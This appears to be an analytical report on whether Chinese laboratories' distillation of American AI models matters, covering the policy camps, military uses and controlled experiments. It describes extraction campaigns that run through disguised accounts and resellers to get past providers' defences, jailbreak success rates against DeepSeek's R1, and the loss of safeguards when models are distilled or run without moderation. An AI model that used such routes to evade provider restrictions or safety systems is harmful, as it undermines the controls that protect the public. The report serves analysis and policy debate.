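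CNAS supports its case with an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI puts the whole fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1 at about 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of Lambert's total exceeds this "by orders of magnitude", but a third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or roughly 8 to 21 times as much. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax would have collected at least 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek at most 4 billion, which is less than the R1 set. Of the three laboratories, the comparison therefore supports CNAS's case only for MiniMax and Moonshot.

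The companies' own behaviour is better evidence. They spend money and skilled staff time on thousands of disguised accounts despite competing in a highly competitive market. CNAS writes that if this were not worthwhile, "it would be a remarkable strategic error". It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. But companies will pursue even a modest benefit if it costs them little, and IAPS itself describes the expected cost of breaking a provider's terms as trivial. So the campaigns show only that distillation is worth more to these companies than they spend on it.

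A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS and IAPS are more cautious than the official. CNAS accepts that nobody has measured the effect directly, since that would mean training the same Chinese model twice, once with the American outputs and once without. IAPS acknowledges that a teacher's outputs do not always improve a student and may not help with reinforcement learning. Both think the government should act anyway, and CNAS wants it to act quickly because AI models are starting to help with AI research. MiniMax, for example, says that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If such help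 speeds up research, a laboratory that catches up now will also improve faster later.

This camp still thinks chips matter, and it wants to restrict both chips and distillation. IAPS repeats Anthropic's point that large-scale distillation itself takes a lot of computing power, so a laboratory with fewer chips can make less use of the outputs it collects.

### Military use of distilled outputs

The first camp also worries about who ends up with the capabilities. An American company can refuse to serve the Chinese military, ban its accounts and train its models to decline dangerous requests, but these measures don't apply to a Chinese model trained on the outputs of an American one. Anthropic told Reuters that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards. CNAS is most concerned about hacking. It expects Chinese models with the cyber skills of the best American ones to help groups such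 as Volt Typhoon, which has already broken into critical infrastructure in the United States.

Reuters looked for military uses in more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Its story, which NDTV published as *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, drew partly on work by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Sunny Cheung, a fellow there, had analysed over 60 of the papers, and he set out his own findings in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026).

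The clearest case is Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), whose researchers wanted a model to summarise military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They trained a Chinese model on code summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the trained model could run entirely inside military networks. Cheung reports that the researchers found no significant difference in quality between the two models' summaries. Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police collected eight responses to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand before training on them. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that sorts social media posts for monitoring.

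Other examples in the Reuters review have less to do with American models. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology distilled an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and the Academy of Military Sciences distilled a target-recognition model for simulated operations at sea. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) describes the drone model's teacher as American, but Reuters does not identify either model's teacher. A military that wants small models for drones can distil its own large ones. Cheung likewise found that most of the research on policing and surveillance distilled Chinese models. For instance, engineers at a state-owned electronics group shrank one to run inside street cameras and pick out faces in poor light.

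Some of Cheung's evidence is also weaker than he suggests. He cites one paper as an attempt to hide distillation from a provider's defences, but its title refers to a different problem, planting backdoors in federated learning (where several parties train a shared model together).

The American models in the clearest cases are old or small, and the tasks are narrow. InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 date from 2022, and many downloadable models could now summarise code or sort posts. Cheung replies that Chinese military journals publish a year or two after the work is done, so the papers show the minimum the PLA can do. This delay is a fair reason not to be reassured by the papers, but it isn't evidence of what the PLA has done since.

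The more important route is probably indirect. Chinese companies distil American models, and the military then adopts the Chinese companies' models. The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research* reports that several PLA procurement documents mention DeepSeek and one mentions Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system analysed 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, and that the same work would take a planning team 48 hours. CNAS adds that the PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

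These documents show that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models, but not how much worse the models would be without distillation from American models. In his summary, Cheung calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI, but in his conclusion he says that its role "is not decisive".

### A useful but secondary input

Lambert, who develops open models, does not draw CNAS's conclusion from his estimate. He responded to Anthropic's first accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He agreed that the tokens MiniMax and Moonshot had collected could meaningfully improve a model's later training, and that Anthropic was right to be concerned. But he did not consider distillation crucial to the abilities of the Chinese laboratories, and he expected its effect on their gap with the American leaders to be hard to measure.

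He describes the benefit as uneven. A laboratory with no training data of its own for a skill can improve very quickly by collecting examples from the best model available. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A Chinese laboratory could collect similar problems, obtain worked solutions from an American model and fine-tune its own model on them. Its model could then make a start on such problems, but to match the leading Chinese models the laboratory would still have to generate and filter much more data, and then do a great deal of reinforcement learning.

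Reinforcement learning is the main reason for this camp's doubts. The student has to learn from its own attempts, which a developer can't replace with text from someone else's model. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning, and the student's developer has to supply it. As laboratories put more of their effort into this stage, example answers collected from a teacher account for a smaller part of the final result. Lambert therefore thinks that distillation mattered more in the past than it does now. DeepSeek's paper on R1 offers some support for this view. It reports that R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning alone and no worked solutions to start it off, learned to reason, though it wrote less readably than R1.

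The first camp replies that a teacher can grade the attempts even if it cannot write them. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued that Chinese laboratories were already using American models in this way. Lambert answered that model graders are unreliable, that the laboratories could not afford to use the strongest American models for grading, and that Anthropic had seen only very small numbers of such requests. His last point fits Anthropic's February report on DeepSeek better than the far larger traffic Anthropic counted in July, but the company has not published how much of the July traffic was for grading.

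Collecting outputs is also easier than training on them effectively. Lambert writes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs, for reasons that are hard to predict. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. OpenThoughts and Olmo, two open projects that publish their training data, struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model worked best. If this is also true inside the Chinese laboratories, American companies could restrict access to their newest models and still leave the most useful teachers available.

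Lambert also doubts that Claude Fable 5 helped to train Moonshot's Kimi K3, but his only reason is that the two models came out too close together. The US agencies claim in their advisory that Fable 5 did help.

Chinese laboratories might also be able to do without American outputs. American companies pay human experts to write worked solutions, often through specialist firms such as Scale AI and Mercor, and China has plenty of mathematicians, doctors and programmers who could do the same work. On this view, Chinese laboratories distil because it is cheaper and easier than hiring experts. CNAS instead takes China's shortage of firms like Scale AI as a sign that its laboratories depend on distillation. The shortage fits both explanations, because laboratories that can distil cheaply have less reason to hire such firms.

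Reuters reported in November 2026 that Zhipu had missed the planned release date of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is early evidence against the idea that cutting off American outputs would make little difference. But it comes from one anonymous person, and new US limits on renting chips abroad took effect in the same month. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week.

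In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, expects measures against distillation to affect some laboratories sooner than limits on computing power would. Such measures disrupt the later training behind intermediate releases. He expects limits on computing power to do more to hold back the large pretraining runs that flagship models need. His view gives the first camp a reason to act against distillation, but it doesn't imply that these measures would be the main constraint on Chinese AI.

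Toner objects mainly to the priority given to distillation. She told the Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She considers several other factors at least as important, including the originality of Chinese researchers, and warned against basing policy on the assumption that they only copy. She also listed other ways American companies lose their secrets. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, who had worked at Google, was found guilty of taking confidential files, many of them about its AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor. A government that concentrates on distillation could neglect the security weaknesses that made these thefts possible.

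Epoch AI approaches the question through computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks how laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power, which it calls compute-poor, could compete with them. Making better use of each chip helps only if the compute-poor laboratories gain more from it than the leaders do. The reasoning fits in one line:

effective gap = (C₁ × e₁) / (C₂ × e₂)

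C₁ and C₂ are the leader's and the follower's computing power, and e₁ and e₂ are the capability each gets per unit of it. Suppose C₁ is ten times C₂ and e₁ equals e₂, so the leader has ten times the follower's capability. A new algorithm that doubles both e₁ and e₂ leaves that ratio at ten. If distillation triples e₂ and leaves e₁ unchanged, the ratio falls to about 3.3.

Epoch applied this test to three strategies. It saw no reason to expect compute-poor laboratories to invent better methods faster than the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying the leaders' published ideas helps, but the leaders also copy. Distillation did best on the test because only followers have a stronger model to learn from. Even so, Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

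A leader can also benefit from distillation, by using models it has not released. Lambert recalls a period when Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was better than the larger Opus then on sale. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had trained Sonnet well on outputs from unreleased versions of Opus. Such a gain raises e₁ as well as e₂.

Epoch AI therefore gives distillation more weight than Lambert does. If its guess is right, distillation matters less than having chips but still offsets much of the disadvantage that the controls create. Lambert agrees with the first camp more about chips than about distillation. He describes distillation as a much easier way to get more computing power than smuggling tens of thousands of chips, and he thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to restrict distillation.

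### Ordinary practice that nobody can fence off

China's Ministry of Commerce has argued the third view most forcefully. On 27 July, after a White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's most advanced model, the ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. The ministry gave a longer argument on 9 September, the day after the US agencies published their advisory.

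The ministry calls distillation a neutral technique through which models learn from one another, according to the English text in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. It says that developers everywhere use distillation, and that the technique spreads the benefits of AI to poorer countries that could not afford to start from scratch. The ministry says that the United States calls this an attack only when Chinese companies do it, and does so to protect a monopoly over computing power and data. It accuses American companies of abusing their dominance by writing unfair terms, including overly broad geographic restrictions, and American security agencies of using state power to serve the interests of a few firms. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China will take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts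 against Chinese companies on this pretext.

The US agencies accept part of this. In their advisory, they call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research" (Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*), but they object to its use on an industrial scale to extract restricted capabilities. The disagreement is therefore about permission, which the ministry says American companies have no right to withhold on such terms. A legal scholar at Xiangtan University builds on this position, proposing, in Cheung's summary, that China let its companies distil foreign models for a set fee, whether or not the owners agree. The scholar argues that copyright protects how something is expressed and not what it does, and that distillation takes only what a model does.

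The charge of double standards depends on what American developers have done. The ministry says that American companies have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models in their own research reports, but neither state outlet's English version identifies a company or a report. In the best known example, Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Hsiao (2026) adds in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on top of Chinese open models.

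These examples show that the borrowing goes both ways, but they do not match the American complaint. Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights for others to use, while Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude. Building a product on published weights is also not distillation, because the developer starts from the model itself instead of training another on its outputs. To show a double standard, the ministry would need an example of an American laboratory breaking a Chinese company's terms or disguising its accounts. The Inkling case counts against a different claim, that a laboratory which learns from a rival's model must be unable to innovate, since few people would say that of Thinking Machines.

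Critics in the United States also point to the companies' own conduct. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has remarked on the irony of the accusations, given that Anthropic trained its models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission. Tom's Hardware makes the same point about pirated books. This weakens the moral case for calling distillation theft, because a company that took other people's writing without consent is badly placed to demand consent for the use of its model's writing. But it doesn't affect whether distillation undermines the chip controls, which is the claim that matters most to CNAS.

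Chinese institutions sometimes treat distillation as a problem. When US officials raised the subject at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended the technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to tell ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection. Researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University have published defences against an attack that reconstructs a model's abilities from its public outputs, because they see the attack as a threat to China's own models.

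Lambert thinks completely blocking distillation is close to impossible when requests come from many accounts and services. A company that considers the danger extreme could withdraw its API and offer its model only inside its own products, but he expects no leading laboratory to give up its API business soon. Chinese developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, and then the provider has no suspicious account to find.

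Laboratories can also switch to different teacher models. When OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the November Reuters report. But imperfect safeguards can still be worth having. If better safeguards did contribute to the delay at Zhipu, they slowed the laboratory without stopping it, and the first camp wants to gain time.

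Restrictions also harm people they do not target. Providers' terms have long forbidden customers to train competing models on the outputs, which worried American academics and builders of open models in 2022 and 2023. Lambert writes that the worry faded in 2024 because no company took action against the smaller developers. The Allen Institute depends on that tolerance. It did not own enough chips to generate the training data for Olmo 3, so it used millions of hours on a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits. Lambert points out that using any training data from a model one does not own is arguably distillation. Toner warned the Senate that efforts to detect distillation will also flag legitimate customers. Washington has also reportedly considered a ban or curbs on foreign open models, which would take away models that American developers now build on.

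The first camp has tried to limit this damage by defining the offence narrowly. CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for large-scale, unauthorised extraction for a foreign adversary or companies under its control. This definition would exclude an American university. But a provider's detection software relies on customers' prompts and accounts, and a Chinese laboratory that conceals its identity by using a reseller may look much like a university research group generating data for a new model.

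### Where the views part

The first two camps disagree mostly about how much of a teacher's ability a student can acquire from text, especially the ability that reinforcement learning produces, and how much computing power this saves after counting what the student's developer uses for its own share of the training. They also disagree about how far Chinese laboratories would have come without distillation. The third camp argues that contracts, sanctions and monitoring cannot stop distillation without drawbacks that outweigh the benefits, and many in the second camp partly agree. If that is wrong, and these defences can slow distillation, the remaining question for the United States is how much longer they would keep the chip controls effective. Measurements can help resolve all of these disputes, but not whether a company that sells its model's answers to the public is entitled to decide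 who may learn from them.

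## How much capability passes through outputs in controlled experiments

Researchers can measure what a student gains from a teacher if they know both models and the training data. They test the student before and after training, or train a second copy of it without the teacher. Early students in 2023 sounded like ChatGPT but knew little more than before training. By 2025, some students solved competition mathematics almost as well as their teachers. Researchers by then had better starting models and much longer training examples, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

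### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023 several groups said they had nearly matched ChatGPT by fine-tuning small open models on its responses. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. They took the conversations from public websites, chat servers and an existing research dataset, so they did not need OpenAI's API. In blind comparisons with ChatGPT's answers, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal or better.

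On standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, however, the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the starting model also did so 13% of the time, and the student 81%. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the starting model's answers and 98% of the student's. Many of these confident, well-organised answers were wrong, and crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors.

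Training for a single task worked better than training on general conversations. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The model with 13 billion parameters scored 20 on that test before either kind of training, 15 after training on the general conversations and 27 after training on the 6,000 targeted pairs. ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted data closed 7 of the 11 points between the model's initial score and ChatGPT's. Some of the gain may come from format, because the test counts only exact matches and the targeted answers were a few words long.

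Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly helps it use what it already has. Starting from a larger model improved the results far more than adding ChatGPT data. They thought that broadly matching ChatGPT would take an enormous and much more varied dataset. They noted that they had not tried using the teacher to grade the student's work or choosing prompts more cleverly, both of which developers now do.

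### A thousand reasoning traces

By 2025 researchers could collect long reasoning traces as well as ordinary answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how few traces they needed to fine-tune a model. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and used the API of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to get a trace and an answer for each. They dropped badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

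The main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for secondary school students. Qwen solved 8 of them before the training and 15 after it. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop made it think for longer and raised its score to 17. Gemini solved 18. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so it is uncertain how close the trained Qwen came to Gemini. The improvement is more certain, because Qwen's score also rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500, a larger set of competition problems.

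The choice of examples made a large difference. Models trained on 1,000 examples picked at random, or by length or variety alone, scored about 30% lower on AIME on average. Training on all 59,000 examples added little. The solutions did not all have to be correct. An automated grader accepted only 53.6% of those in the final set of 1,000, and the researchers deliberately kept the rest to teach the process of reasoning.

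The traces probably taught Qwen to work at length, check its steps and try again, using mathematics it had already learned in pretraining. A thousand solutions, almost half of them wrong, could hardly teach a model much new mathematics. This explanation fits what Gudibande and colleagues said about fine-tuning, except that Qwen had much more ability for fine-tuning to bring out than the models of 2023 did. If it is right, a developer needs a strong pretrained model of its own for a small number of traces to help this much.

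### Distillation against reinforcement learning

A developer without a teacher would still train its model, so a fairer baseline is the same model after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made this comparison in *DeepSeek-R1*, training one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The reinforcement learning copy scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The fine-tuned copy scored 72.6% and 62.1%. Their scores were closer on MATH-500, at 91.6% for the reinforcement learning copy and 94.3% for the fine-tuned one.

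Reinforcement learning had worked much better on DeepSeek's own, far larger pretrained model, raising its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The result was R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without first being shown worked solutions. The larger model seems to have developed ways of reasoning that the smaller one did not develop by trial and error but could learn from examples.

DeepSeek appears to have trained these students by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which a customer who could obtain the traces through an API could also do. Muennighoff and colleagues describe this method, and the model cards that *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* cites also describe fine-tuning. Epoch AI, however, says in a note that the students learned from R1's full token probabilities.

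In a later comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than a distilled one. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, averaged 93.6% on reasoning tests, while a version distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%. Another version trained with reinforcement learning averaged only 85.1%, probably because its practice questions were too easy. Averages above 90% leave little room to tell good models apart, so this does not overturn DeepSeek's result on the harder AIME problems. But it suggests that the benefit of a teacher depends on the quality of the developer's own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's 25.6-point gap on AIME partly reflects how well it trained a small model with reinforcement learning in an early attempt.

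### Data, student size and teacher strength

Muennighoff and colleagues also collected published results for other models of about 32 billion parameters. The table compares their student, without the extra thinking time, with three students trained on other teachers' outputs.

| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
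| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's student | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The two students of R1 best show the effect of more data. The one trained on about 47 times as many examples scored 9.3 points higher on AIME and 4 points higher on GPQA. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B were trained on equal numbers of examples but had different teachers. Bespoke-32B, trained on outputs from R1, scored 20 points higher on AIME than Sky-T1, trained on outputs from QwQ-32B-preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. R1 itself scored 79.8% on that test, and QwQ-32B-preview scored 50.0%. Different teams built the student models with different questions and filters, so neither comparison isolates a single cause.

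The table also suggests another reason why s1 gained so little from training on 59,000 traces instead of 1,000. With 1,000, its AIME score was already close to Gemini's, so it had little to gain from more Gemini traces. Extra traces from a stronger teacher might have helped much more.

In Epoch AI's comparison of DeepSeek's students, the AIME score fell from 72.6% with 32 billion parameters to 69.7% with 14 billion, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. The smallest student scored 83.9% on the easier MATH problems but 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give about 25%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. The laboratories accused of distilling American models build much larger models than these, so size should limit them less.

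Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied these effects under much tighter control. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text, with up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts real text, so a lower number is better. A single formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1%:

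S = T + T^(−a) × [1 + (T / (d × U))^(1/f)]^(−c × f) × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

S is the student's loss and T is the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. U is the loss the student would reach with ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so its loss approaches the teacher's. The terms in front of that bracket grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. A stronger teacher can therefore make the student better or worse. Suppose the teacher's loss falls by 0.10. If the imitation part of the formula rises by 0.04, the student's loss falls by 0.06. If the imitation part rises by 0.12, the student's loss rises by 0.02. Researchers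 call the second case the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on how well the two models learn, not only on their sizes, and that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

Ordinary pretraining always caught up with distillation once the student had enough data or computing power, but larger students needed more of both. Distillation is therefore most useful to a developer training a large model with limited data or computing power. The developer also needs an existing teacher, because a developer training a teacher for only one student would do better to train the student directly. API customers can use a teacher that another company has already built.

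But the formula can't predict the results of a campaign against Claude. Busbridge and colleagues used distillation for pretraining and gave the student the teacher's full probabilities, which API customers usually don't get. Loss on web text is also a poor measure of whether a model can debug a program. The capacity gap is the finding most likely to apply more widely. Lambert reports that the open projects OpenThoughts and Olmo had trouble improving their results with the strongest available teachers, and the capacity gap may help explain why.

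### Skills outside the training examples

Student models from 2023 improved on the tasks their training data covered and hardly anywhere else. Student models trained to reason do better, at least on new problems of a familiar kind. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training questions that shared long strings of words with the test questions, and their student model still solved far more test problems than it had before training.

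It is harder to tell whether training in one subject helps with another. The s1 student gained 7.6 points on GPQA's science questions. Just over half of the questions originally collected came from one mathematics dataset, but the collection also included physics, chemistry and biology problems, so the student may have learned about science directly. Training one student on mathematics alone and another on a mixture of subjects of the same size could test this.

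Every student in the table gained less on GPQA than the best student gained on AIME, even with 800,000 examples. This may be because a habit such as checking a result against a simple case helps with many problems, whereas a fact about a chemical reaction has to appear in the training data. Epoch AI sees a similar weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from the full-size ones. It reports that human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but that the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. As in 2023, people who compare two answers may not notice how much less the student knows.

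A developer can therefore acquire a narrow skill with much less computing power than a teacher model's full range of abilities would require. Epoch AI draws the same distinction and warns that developers may have optimised distilled models for particular benchmarks, in which case the published scores would overstate how well the models perform in general use.

### Full traces, summaries and answers alone

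Leading American providers now hide their models' raw reasoning, so the value of a distillation campaign depends partly on how much less a student model learns without it. Training examples have grown much longer since developers began to include such reasoning. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens (roughly 190 per prompt), while OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens (more than 8,000 per prompt). Lambert writes that data without the reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on.

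Lambert knows the practice well, but he offers this as a judgement, without measurements. Comparing the 2023 and 2025 results doesn't settle the question either, because the later researchers also started from far better models. Muennighoff and colleagues compared different selections of traces with each other, but did not compare training on traces with training on answers alone. To measure the loss, researchers would have to train three copies of one model on the same questions and the same teacher's responses, giving one the full traces, another the summaries and the third only the answers.

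A summary probably falls somewhere in between. It can show the student which approach worked, but it tends to leave out the false starts and corrections, which may be the most useful part if the traces mainly teach a model to notice its mistakes and keep going. A worked solution in the visible answer is also likely to leave out the false starts, because it is written for a reader.

Answers alone are still useful because a developer can check its own model's attempts against them, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1-Zero on mathematics. A laboratory could use a stronger model's answers as the key for problems that have no published solution. This takes far more computation than learning from traces. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses during training (10,400 steps with 512 responses each), whereas s1 learned from 1,000. Hiding the traces therefore makes a teacher's outputs harder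 to use, but not worthless.

### Records of agents using tools

Anthropic says that several of the campaigns it detected targeted agentic coding and tool use. AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA do not test these skills, and there is reason to think that mathematics results are a poor guide to them.

In a mathematical solution, the teacher writes everything the student needs. In a coding session, much of the text comes from the computer, such as file contents, error messages and test results. A student trained on the record learns how the teacher responded to those particular messages. When it works alone, it may run a different command and get a message that appears nowhere in the data. Longer tasks, which may involve hundreds of steps, create more chances for this to happen. CNAS makes the related point that using American models as graders is likely to have a substantially different effect on problems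 that take 10,000 tokens to solve than on problems that take 10 million.

Coding has an advantage too, since developers can run a program's tests and keep only the sessions that ended in working code. A student can imitate a transcript of Claude fixing a bug, but to let it practise for itself, the developer has to rebuild the setting Claude worked in, including the codebase, the tools and a reliable test. Lambert says prompts are now often the hardest part of a training set to obtain, especially those with a carefully designed environment for reinforcement learning.

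### Passing the teacher

A student model trained only to imitate its teacher is unlikely to surpass it. Gudibande and colleagues considered the teacher's ability a rough upper limit. In its paper, DeepSeek makes the same argument about human examples and gives it as a reason for trying reinforcement learning without them. Reinforcement learning can reward a method that no teacher has shown the model.

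Even imitation does not strictly limit a student to its teacher's level. In some runs by Busbridge and colleagues, students whose teachers were weak compared with them ended up predicting text better than those teachers did. This result concerns loss on web text, not the ability to solve problems.

DeepSeek's comparison does not show whether a distilled reasoning model can surpass its teacher after reinforcement learning of its own, because it included one copy of Qwen trained on the teacher's outputs and another trained with reinforcement learning, but no copy trained with both.

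A developer at the AI company Zyphra, who blogs as Beren, agrees with Lambert that distilled examples are only a start. Without a teacher, he says, a developer can repeatedly fine-tune the model on the best of its own attempts, which works but uses more computing power. In his experience, developers have more trouble building varied practice environments that a model cannot cheat and scoring its attempts reliably, and the start is seldom what holds them back. If he is right, a student model could surpass its teacher, but only part of its capability would come from the teacher. He is drawing on his experience in the field, not on an experiment, and Zyphra itself distils other models.

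### Whether safeguards carry over

Gudibande and colleagues tested student models on a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out offensive text. Students trained on more ChatGPT data gave less offensive responses, because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT did. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, warn that a distilled model may acquire a teacher's skills without its safeguards.

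That result may not apply to the campaigns of 2026, because the safeguards a student picks up probably depend on what its developer chose to collect. The students of 2023 learned from ordinary conversations, in which ChatGPT sometimes refused. A dataset of code and mathematics would contain few refusals, and a developer could delete those. Avoiding offensive language is also much easier than refusing to help with a cyberattack when the user keeps rephrasing the request.

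Weak safeguards in a model are also hard to attribute to distillation. DeepSeek tested R1 and V3, its ordinary chat model, on 1,120 safety questions and had GPT-4o judge the responses. Both models were trained from the same pretrained model, but 25.2% of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 17.6% of V3's. When DeepSeek added instructions designed to get round the safeguards, the figures rose to 85.9% and 36.4%. Training after pretraining can evidently make a large difference to how a model responds to such attacks.

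Part of a company's protection may also lie outside the model. DeepSeek's own service uses a separate system to review conversations and withdraw dangerous responses, and with that system R1's unsafe rate under attack was 4.3%. A student doesn't acquire the system by training on a teacher's responses, and anyone who downloads R1's weights can run the model without it. The warning about safeguards is therefore partly right, for a reason that has little to do with what students learn. Researchers could test the rest of the warning by putting the same dangerous requests to a teacher, its student and a copy of the student that wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs.

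### From small students to a leading laboratory

Experiments on small models are good evidence that a method can work. DeepSeek's student models show that a model can learn a great deal of reasoning from text, and s1 shows that the first large improvement can come from very few examples. Small-model experiments are much less useful for judging how valuable Claude's outputs are to a company such as Moonshot.

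Busbridge and colleagues found that larger students benefit from distillation up to larger budgets. If that also holds for reasoning traces, experiments with small students could understate the value of distillation. The choice of baseline has the opposite effect, because the Qwen model behind s1 had not been trained to reason at length and almost any good traces would have helped it. Moonshot already has reasoning data, reinforcement learning and earlier models that it can use as teachers. A gain of seven AIME problems over a model that had none of these is a poor estimate of how much Claude's outputs add to what Moonshot has.

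Most of the published student models were also only fine-tuned, whereas a laboratory would go on to use reinforcement learning. That further training could build on the student's early advantage, as CNAS expects, or largely erase it if a model trained without a teacher eventually reaches the same level. CNAS estimates that testing this on a leading model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Academics could run a smaller test by taking two copies of an open model, fine-tuning one on a teacher's outputs, giving both the same reinforcement learning and measuring whether the gap between them grows or shrinks.

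The same experiment could include a third copy trained on the outputs of an open-weight model. Bespoke-32B scored 63.3% on AIME after being trained on traces from R1, which anyone can download, so its developers did not need an American company's API. If the copy trained on Claude's outputs scored much higher than one trained on the outputs of the best open-weight model, the difference would directly measure what Chinese laboratories gain from getting around Anthropic's restrictions.

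## How much computing power distillation saves

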